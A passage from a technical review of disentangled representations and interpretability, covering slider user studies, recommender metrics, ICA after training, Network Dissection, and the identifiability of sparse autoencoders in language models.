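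The β-TCVAE may also have had an unfair advantage. Its high reconstruction error suggests that it can produce only a narrow range of digits, and because the targets come from the model itself, random slider movements are more likely to match them. Ross and colleagues considered this explanation and replied that the model with labels was easier to use than the β-TCVAE despite having a lower reconstruction error. That is a fair defence of the model with labels, but it doesn't explain the β-TCVAE's lead over the autoencoder.

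The exclusions, by contrast, probably made the gap between the ten-dimensional autoencoder and the ten-dimensional model with labels (35% against 71%) look smaller than it is. Ross and colleagues dropped anyone who solved none of the seven questions, which left 105 of 156 people. They kept only 42% of those who used the autoencoder, compared with 88% of those who used the model with labels.

Ten students also did the task while thinking aloud and could type names next to the sliders. With five dimensions, only about 20% of them could name any given slider of the autoencoder. Different students gave similar names, such as "rotation" and "thickness", to several sliders of the model with labels. For the β-TCVAE, they wrote names like "3-5-6" and "6-7", which suggest that the slider turned one digit into another. One student felt they understood what some dimensions did but had no agreed word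 for it, so a missing name doesn't always mean a lack of understanding.

More dimensions made even the best model harder to follow. Students rated how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that they understood many of the dimensions. The model with labels scored 3.6 with five dimensions and 2.4 with ten. Students who did not understand a model moved one slider at a time until the agreement percentage stopped rising. This slow method can solve a question without any understanding of the model.

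### Guessing one dimension at a time

The simpler task is closer to the way papers present latent traversals. Participants saw a picture and guessed whether one of its latent dimensions had a low, medium or high value. To help them, the screen also showed either traversals of that dimension or example pictures grouped by level. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

No difference between the models on this task passed the threshold. With example pictures, participants were right more often with the true factors than with the autoencoder on dSprites (75% against 61%), but less often on Sinelines (65% against 81%). Their ratings of whether a dimension made sense barely differed between models. On Sinelines with example pictures, all three averages were between 3.7 and 3.8 out of 5.

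In the pilot, students matched pictures by eye without working out what the dimension meant. Some true factors were also hard to judge from still pictures. A rotation near zero looks almost the same as one near a full turn, so "low" and "high" are almost impossible to tell apart. Online participants were almost always right about y-position but struggled with x-position in traversals, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures.

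These results cast doubt on the informal evidence for InfoGAN, β-VAE and many later methods. A row of still images can make an entangled code look clear or a true factor look obscure, and viewers' confidence does not show when they have been misled.

### User studies from 2022 to 2026

Later slider studies have mostly tested interfaces. *GANSlider* (2022) varies the number and type of sliders that control a face generator, with directions chosen by principal component analysis. It hides the distance to the target because some of Ross and colleagues' participants had relied on that number and ignored what the sliders did. *LatentGandr* (2026) compares a newer interface with GANSlider. Users of the newer interface reached similar accuracy but needed more time and more interactions. Their pictures often looked closer to the target even when the measured distance was larger. Eight of Ross and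 colleagues' ten students had complained of a similar mismatch, so the usefulness of a slider test depends on how well it measures likeness.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) tests whether people can classify learned dimensions, which takes a more modest kind of understanding than predicting what changing a dimension would do. Participants looked at grids of pictures for 1,059 dimensions taken from vision models and classified each dimension as semantic, visual, a mixture of both, or neither. After attention checks, 432 of 570 participants remained. Individual raters were most accurate for "neither" (72%) and least accurate for mixtures (57%). When they misclassified a mixture, they chose "semantic" and "visual" about equally often, as would be expected if different raters noticed different parts of it.

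*LatentVerse* includes a survey of people who have used the toolkit on their own codes, with questions about whether it helps them interpret and compare representations. Such surveys warrant caution because participants in Ross and colleagues' study reported similar understanding of very different models. None of these studies repeats the comparison between entangled and disentangled codes for the diffusion and flow-matching models that now lead the benchmarks.

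### Recommender systems

In *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) tested the link without human participants. They trained five models that turn a user's past choices into a code and recommend new items. PureSVD is linear, MultiDAE is a denoising autoencoder, and MultiVAE, β-VAE and MacridVAE are VAEs. The four datasets covered CDs on Amazon, films on MovieLens, businesses on Yelp and children's books on Goodreads.

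These datasets have no ground-truth factors, so Dervishaj and colleagues built some. For three of the datasets, they automatically grouped the 100 most popular tags or categories into 20 clusters. Each cluster defined a factor, which a user had if at least half of their items belonged to that cluster. For Goodreads, they used readers' bookshelves, after merging similar shelves and dropping uninformative ones.

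In a comparison of recommender models on four datasets, disentanglement was not consistently linked to recommendation quality. MacridVAE gave the best recommendations on all four datasets but had the highest DCI disentanglement only on Goodreads. PureSVD was the most disentangled on Amazon and Yelp, where its recommendations were worse than those of all four neural models.

They also had great difficulty reproducing earlier scores by Nema and colleagues (2021).

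| β-VAE disentanglement | Reported earlier | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.745 | 0.188 |
| Goodreads | 0.484 | 0.105 |

Other types of classifier did not close the gap, and the original code was not available. One measure of recommendation quality was up to 43% lower than reported. Dervishaj and colleagues attribute the differences in recommendation quality to how they converted ratings and chose the number of latent dimensions. The disentanglement scores depend on how researchers build the factors, so they can differ widely between studies.

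Disentanglement correlated with their two measures of interpretability, with coefficients between 0.51 and 0.95. But much of this correlation results from how the scores are calculated, because they all use the same classifiers. For each factor, a classifier predicts from a user's code whether the user has that factor. DCI disentanglement uses the classifiers' own estimates of how much each dimension matters. The interpretability measures use LIME or SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a single prediction, and average the results over users. They then compare every pair of classifiers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two classifiers rely on the dimensions in the same proportions and 1 if they rely on entirely different dimensions.

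Suppose the factors are a taste for comedy and a taste for horror. The comedy classifier gives dimension 1 an importance of 0.8 and dimension 2 an importance of 0.2, while the horror classifier does the reverse. DCI disentanglement is 1 minus the entropy of the proportions 0.8 and 0.2, or 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy of the average proportions minus the average entropy, which is also 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. For two factors, the two formulas always give the same score if they start from the same importances and each classifier's importances add up to 1. With more factors, the scores can differ because DCI compares all the classifiers at once while the interpretability measures average over pairs, but they still measure the same property.

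The correlation therefore mainly shows that different ways of estimating importance tend to agree. A code could get a perfect score on every measure even if its dimensions followed clusters of tags that made no sense to anyone.

### Meaning depends on the person

Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, defines an interpretable representation as one that lets people predict how a change in the data would change the code, and how a change in the code would change the data. People tend to see and hear the world in terms of its separate causes, so a disentangled code for pictures or sounds is often interpretable. Whitney expects this not to hold for other kinds of data. For example, the best and most independent factor for predicting stock prices might combine public opinion in the news, consumer confidence and the chance that the Federal Reserve will raise interest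 rates. A code that gave each of these its own dimension would be easier to understand but would represent the factors that drive prices less accurately.

Ross and colleagues used shapes, curves and digits, whose factors most people can recognise. Their results may not carry over to finance or medicine, where people might most want a network to find factors they don't already know.

*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* develops a mathematical framework for the same concern. It distinguishes the factors that generated the data from the concepts a particular person uses. Biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people know nothing about these processes and think of its redness. Concepts also vary between people. A doctor may need an explanation that uses the concept "intraepithelial", which would only confuse a patient.

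The paper's test of a shared vocabulary is whether the person can transfer names from their own concepts to the code. Imagine that they have a knob for each concept, such as size, and can watch the code while turning it. They can name a dimension "size" if two conditions hold:

1. The dimension responds to size and to no other concept.
2. It always rises, or always falls, as size increases, at least on average.

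Disentanglement is equivalent to the first condition but doesn't guarantee the second, so a disentangled code can still be unreadable. In dSprites, for example, a dimension could encode the six scales, from smallest to largest, as 3, 1, 6, 2, 5 and 4. This would not lower MIG, because mutual information ignores the order of values, but a person moving the slider would see the heart shrink and grow without any pattern. A continuous, invertible mapping of a continuous factor can't scramble its order like this, so the risk is greatest for discrete codes.

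Labels don't completely solve the problem either. The paper describes a network that learns shape and size from labelled sprites, all in the centre of the picture. Its shape and size dimensions can later help predict whether a sprite is near the top right or bottom left corner, so they also contain some information about position. Someone who trusted the dimensions' names would miss this. The paper also points out that labels usually come from existing collections rather than from the person who will use the code.

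People may fail to understand a model even when its concepts match their own, because they can be inattentive or have too much information to take in. A perfect match isn't always necessary, since people often communicate well without agreeing exactly on what their words mean. The paper leaves the question of which transformations people can follow to user studies.

### Training for local and simple effects

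In *Where and What?*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) accept that training without labels cannot reveal which description of colour users prefer, but argue that readable dimensions share some properties that training can encourage. They add preferences for two of these properties to a GAN with a code.

The first, spatial constriction, is that a dimension should affect a limited area of the picture. For each dimension, the generator learns a mask made of a few soft-edged rectangles, and the dimension can change the generator's internal features only inside the mask. A dimension for a person's fringe, for example, should affect the upper part of the face.

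The second, perceptual simplicity, is that changing one dimension should have a simple visible effect. The program generates pictures before and after changing one dimension, and trains another network to recover both codes from them. The penalty counts each estimate's error in the changed dimension, but for the other dimensions it counts only the error in the average of the two estimates. If the true value is 0 and the estimates are 0.5 and −0.5, the penalty is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for the changed dimension but zero for an unchanged one. Training therefore favours a generator in which the effect of each single dimension is easy to recognise.

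Zhu and colleagues also found a way to detect rotated codes. They rotated the axes of a code with independent Gaussian dimensions for wall colour and floor colour in 3D Shapes. Rotation leaves total correlation at zero, but the sum of the visible changes along one axis, as measured by an image-recognition network, was lowest at the angles where the axis followed a single colour.

They turned this into a label-free score for choosing between models and applied it to 1,800 models trained on dSprites. Its ranking correlated only weakly with DCI's (0.44), because models that leave out factors also produce little visible change. Among models with more than four active dimensions, the correlation rose to 0.72.

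Their model had an average FactorVAE score of 92% on 3D Shapes, compared with 84% for InfoGAN. For photographs of faces, they inspected traversals themselves and identified dimensions for hair thickness, smiles and head angle. They did not test whether other people could use these dimensions, and Ross and colleagues' results show that traversals can be misleading.

Both preferences can also work against factors that people understand easily. An object's position is one of the easiest properties to name, but changing it can affect any part of the picture. On dSprites, the masks lowered the FactorVAE score from 84% to 81%, so Zhu and colleagues left them out. Their measure of visible change also gave a very low value to colour saturation in photographs of faces, even though saturation had its own dimension.

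## Features in networks not trained to be disentangled

Most neural networks learn to classify pictures or predict text, and nothing in their training penalizes dependence between dimensions. Their internal codes may still separate some factors. If the factors are present but mixed, a further step might separate them without retraining the network.

### Single units and the rotation test

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested whether single units, the individual dimensions of a network layer, detect things that people can name. They used pictures labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes:

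1. For each unit, mark the places in the pictures where its response is in its top 0.5%.
2. Compare the marked area with the labelled area of every concept. The score is the overlap divided by the total area that the two cover together.
3. If the best score is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector of that concept.
4. Count the distinct concepts that have a detector in the layer.

The threshold is lenient. If the marked and labelled areas each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of only 77 pixels is enough. A "detector" can therefore miss most of its concept and respond to many other things, so it is not necessarily disentangled in the strict sense.

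Bau and colleagues then randomly rotated the representation in a 256-unit layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise places. After the rotation, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotated representation contains the same information, because the next layer can undo the rotation and give the same answers. So the network's original axes matched human concepts better than the randomly rotated ones did, but its accuracy didn't depend on that match.

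Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for a late layer of 256 units, compared with 91% of labels written by people. For the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of those written by people. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) classify the units that people could interpret. In the first layer, 36 of 57 responded to colours, and in the late layer, 114 of 194 responded to objects.

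The axes do not have this special role in every network. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeats the rotation test on ConvNeXt, a newer image classifier, and inside the building blocks of ResNet-50, another classifier. In both, the percentage of interpretable units tended to rise as the axes rotated away from the originals. A higher percentage does not necessarily mean more distinct concepts, since many rotated units might match the same few. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a network's own units are the best ones to interpret.

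Some neurons in the brain also seem to encode separate factors. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, compared a β-VAE for faces with single neurons in a part of the macaque brain that responds to faces. The factors the β-VAE learned, such as age and gender, corresponded strongly to those that single neurons encoded, more so than for the baseline models. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing* describes the match as one-to-one for several neurons, which doesn't show that the whole population is disentangled. The same paper notes that its disentangled model doesn't seem to represent fine details, such as the relative position and size of the eyes, which earlier work had found in the face areas of primate brains.

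### What training on tasks determines

A network's answers do little to determine its internal representation. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) divides a classifier into a representation and a head that turns it into answers. The answers determine a property of the representation only if the property holds for every allowed pair of representation and head that gives those answers. Most properties of interest do not meet this condition. For example, a network that classifies whether a heart is on the left could store only the heart's horizontal position, or it could also store the vertical position and have a head that ignores it.

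Training on many tasks makes it harder for a network to discard factors, but it doesn't by itself determine the axes. Suppose a network has one head per task, and each head takes a weighted sum of the code. If code A contains x and y, and code B contains their sum and difference, the heads can produce the same outputs from either code by using different weights. A penalty on the number of dimensions each head reads could favor one code over the other. For example, a task that depends only on x needs one dimension of code A but two of code B.

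Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, classifiers and language models that fit unlimited data perfectly learn the same last-layer code every time, up to a linear transformation. Linear ICA can resolve the kind of ambiguity that remains.

### Applying ICA after training

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea and distinguishes two properties. A code is statistically identifiable if every training run finds the same one, apart from simple changes. It is structurally identifiable if every run finds the code that matches the true factors. The second property implies the first, but runs can also agree on a code that doesn't match the true factors.

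Their first theorem extends the result on last layers to earlier ones, including the codes of ordinary autoencoders. If two runs produce the same outputs and neither decoder stretches or squeezes small distances much, distances between codes are close to distances between outputs in both runs. The two codes are therefore roughly the same up to rotation, reflection and shift. If the decoders change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the remaining mismatch is at most a constant times √(2L + L²). This bound loosens quickly as L grows, with the square root rising from 0.14 at L = 0.01 to 0.46 at L = 0.1.

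A second theorem shows that applying ICA to such codes removes most of the remaining rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the dimensions undetermined. These two results concern agreement between runs and assume little about the data. Matching the true factors also requires that the factors be independent and non-Gaussian, that the process that turns them into data nearly preserve distances, and that the autoencoder reconstruct perfectly. The condition on distances excludes the scrambled codes of the impossibility theorem, which stretch some regions and compress others.

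A white square that moves sideways meets this condition, because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square starts. If its size also varies, larger squares change more pixels per step, but the distortion stays bounded as long as both factors have limited ranges. Unlike a β-VAE, ICA can separate x and y even when they affect the picture equally.

Nelson and colleagues first tested agreement between pairs of separately trained models. Their target was the agreement achieved by the best rigid transformation, which is calculated from both models' codes. ICA, which is applied to each model separately, closed between 25% of the gap to this target (for two small language models) and 59% (for two masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of pictures). It made the codes more alike, but they were still far from identical.

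They then compared ordinary autoencoders with disentangling methods on four image datasets, varying only a penalty on large weights. The first three columns are averages over the datasets.

| Method | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness | Modularity on 3D Shapes | Modularity on MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
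| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

On 3D Shapes, ICA more than doubled modularity. It hardly helped on MPI3D, here photographs of a real robot, and the autoencoder with ICA was less compact than either VAE. Nelson and colleagues took the VAE results from an earlier paper and, like that paper, used labels to choose their best models. They did not compare against the diffusion models that lead newer benchmarks. The 3D Shapes result is still striking because it suggests that an ordinary autoencoder had learned something close to a linear mixture of the factors.

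A practical test used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope pictures of cells. The task was to recognise cells in which researchers had altered a particular gene, using pictures from batches that the classifier had not seen. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. Averaged over six genes, it was 0.69 for the original representation, 0.72 after whitening (which makes the dimensions uncorrelated with equal variance) and 0.73 after whitening and ICA. Whitening followed by a random rotation gave 0.70. Rotation can change the score because the classifier used decision trees, which split the data on one dimension at a time. The gains from ICA were small but appeared for all six genes. They don't show that any dimension matches a single biological cause.

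### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

ICA can find at most as many features as the code has dimensions, but large language models may use many more. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the network must represent three features. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the layer's activations are (1, 0). Taking the dot product with each direction gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero leaves only the correct feature. If the first two features are active together, the same procedure finds both at half strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and the activations are (0, 0). Superposition therefore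 works only if few features are active at once. It also makes single units hard to interpret, because one unit can respond to several features, as the first unit here responds to all three.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such features from the activations x of a trained network. Its encoder computes a strength f_i(x) for each feature, with negative values set to zero, and its decoder adds up the feature directions w_i in those proportions:

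x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) w_i

Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the offset b to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖w_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, so the SAE describes each input with only a few. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of w_i because otherwise training could reduce it by making strengths tiny and directions very long. The penalty also makes strengths too small. If a single feature with a direction of length 1 has a true strength a, the loss is lowest at a − λ/2. Newer versions such as TopK avoid this by keeping only the K strongest features instead of penalizing strengths.

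*Scaling Monosemanticity* applies SAEs to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The three SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on average for each token (a word or part of a word), and these features together explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some features had clear subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and responded to them in pictures as well as text. But 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

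### Sparse activity instead of independence

| | Methods such as FactorVAE | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | at most the number of dimensions | more than the number of dimensions |
| Main assumption | factors vary independently | few features are active at once |
| Use | changes how the model itself learns | analyses a model after training |

*Scaling Monosemanticity* treats dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, as part of the broader disentangling literature, differing from the rest mainly in the number of features.

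Sparsity and independence are different requirements. The x-position of a heart can be independent of every other factor, but it always has some value, so it is not sparse. Conversely, rare features can depend on each other. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give the example of a sentence about a burglary that mentions both a muddy footprint and a broken window. Each is rare in ordinary text, but both are more likely in a crime report. An SAE can in principle represent them separately, but a total correlation penalty would discourage this.

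The contrast in timing is less strict. ICA after training and the search for directions in trained GANs also leave the original model unchanged.

### When sparse dictionaries recover the true features

Sparsity removes one part of the older identifiability problem, because representing the same data along rotated axes would take several active values where the true features take only one. SlowVAE uses the same effect for changes between video frames.

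Chen and colleagues prove that, under specific conditions, their SAE training algorithm recovers every true feature. They assume that activations are sums of a few of these features with non-negative strengths, and they allow more features than dimensions. The algorithm adjusts each unit's threshold to control how often it is active, instead of penalizing how strongly it activates. They also develop a practical version, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), in which groups of units have different target frequencies.

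The settings matter a great deal. In a survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) highlight tests by Chen and colleagues on artificial data with 128 known features. Chen's team counted a feature as recovered if its direction closely matched a learned one.

| Method | Setting | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 features kept per input | 98.4% |
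| TopK | 50 features kept per input | 23.4% |
| GBA | target frequencies cover the true range | 100% |
| GBA | target frequencies miss part of the range | 3.9% |

Nobody knows the right number of active features in a real language model, or their frequencies. Both methods can therefore fail badly without anyone being able to detect the failure by comparing their results with known features.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) mentions another theorem, by Cui and colleagues, which guarantees recovery when features are extremely sparse and no two of their directions have a positive dot product. The three directions in the example above meet the dot product condition. But in d dimensions, at most 2d directions can meet it, far fewer than the millions of features that researchers look for in language models.

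Dorrell instead studies which dictionaries minimise the objective when the data don't follow a convenient model. He proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that turns on only while another is active, which rules out natural hierarchies. Suppose the true features are "animal" and "dog", with perpendicular directions of length 1, and "dog" is active only when "animal" is. A dog then adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A dictionary with one direction for animals in general and another for dogs, halfway between the two true directions, describes a dog with a single feature of strength 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, but the second has the lower penalty. Its "animal" feature is inactive for dogs, a phenomenon researchers call absorption.

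Correlated factors are a problem for sparsity penalties as well as for penalties on dependence. A penalty on dependence favours the sum and difference of height and foot length, and a sparsity penalty favours combined features for properties that occur together in a hierarchy. Dorrell's conditions for stable features resemble the factorized support of Roth and colleagues. Features are stable if, whenever one is off, the others can still reach the extremes of their range. "Dog" fails this test because it can't be active while "animal" is off.

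The number of features also depends partly on the SAE size the researcher chooses. A small SAE may have one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one has separate features for base64 digits and letters. Dorrell shows that, as the dictionary widens, the objective keeps dividing the data until every direction in which data points lie has its own feature. A split in a larger SAE is therefore not evidence that the language model makes the same distinction.

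### Different runs, different features

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier tests of whether repeated training finds the same features, as it would if the data determined them. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur between runs. This suggests that some groups of features are identifiable even though the individual directions within them are not.

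To test the effect of the amount of training data, Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Each feature has one direction in the encoder and one in the decoder. Two features count as counterparts if they are paired both when features are matched by encoder direction and when they are matched by decoder direction. They count as a close match if both cosine similarities are also above 0.7. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

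| Tokens | Standard SAE: counterparts | Standard SAE: close matches | BatchTopK: counterparts | BatchTopK: close matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch rather than for each input. SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens had reconstruction very close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million, although most features did not closely match. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found a particular set of features, as it was for VAEs.

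Counterparts that don't closely match can have unrelated meanings. In one pair, the first SAE's feature responded to medical topics, while the second's responded to mathematical expressions and code. The percentages may also overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both features have the same index number. This would be very unlikely by chance among thousands of features, so it suggests that the runs started from the same random weights.

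Their theorem makes the older problem explicit. More data makes two SAEs converge on the same features only if training reaches the best solution and that solution is unique apart from feature order, and data alone can't make it unique.

### Curved concepts

An SAE describes each feature as a direction, but some concepts need several dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the activations for days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, form a loop. Those for colours, temperatures and years also form smooth curves or surfaces. Moving the activations from the centre of the "Wednesday" group to that of the "Thursday" group changed the model's answers smoothly, so the model uses this structure.

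An SAE could capture a curved concept compactly, with a small group of features that spans the space containing the curve and is active for all its values. It could also tile the curve with features that each cover one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse decoder captures the concept compactly if it reconstructs well and its feature directions overlap little enough. For a concept that occupies k dimensions, the result requires the cosine similarity between any two dictionary directions to be below 1/(2k − 1), which is one third for k = 2 and one fifth for k = 3.

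They tested this on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. Compact capture was best when the SAE used about four features per input. With fewer, it split the shapes across unrelated features, while using more made many overlapping features active for each point, which they call dilution.

On Llama, they trained five types of SAE and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None of these captured the concepts compactly. Reconstruction of a concept kept improving as more features were added, well beyond the number its dimensions would require. For the concept of years, most SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone looking at one of these features alone could easily miss that it belonged to a timeline.

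Tiling also helps explain why runs differ. If a concept lies evenly around a circle, shifting every tile by half its width gives an equally good description. Sparsity therefore doesn't solve the rotation problem within a concept that needs several dimensions, as it does for separate features. Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of features by measuring which ones tend to be active together or exclude each other. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider it an unreliable workaround because many features respond to more than one concept.

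### Judging features without known answers

*Scaling Monosemanticity* says that its objective is only a proxy for interpretability and that there is no ground truth for checking whether it balances reconstruction and sparsity correctly. Instead of running user studies like those with sliders, researchers often ask another model to describe a feature and test whether the description predicts when the feature is active. These scores can also be misleading, since Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in several settings, SAEs had similar average scores whether the language model was trained or had random weights.

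Researchers who use SAEs can intervene in the network they study, an advantage they would not have with a collection of photographs. When asked to forget a word, Claude 3 Sonnet normally replied that it had. When a feature for internal conflict was raised to twice its maximum, the model instead output the word and an explanation that it could not forget. This is evidence that the feature can affect behaviour, but not that it normally has this effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by activating a previously dormant pathway.

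The survey therefore separates four questions: whether an SAE recovers the true features, whether its descriptions are accurate, whether the features belong to the model's own computation, and whether they are useful for a task. A good result on one doesn't settle the others. SAEs don't always outperform simpler methods. In a test of steering language models to answer in a chosen language, directions taken directly from the activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for SAE features. The two methods acted on different layers, so the SAE may not be the only reason for the gap.

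Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend that researchers start with a classifier trained on labels when they already know which property they want to predict, and with directions taken from the activations when they want to control a model's output. They see a stronger case for SAEs when one set of features can help answer many questions or reveal properties that nobody thought to look for.
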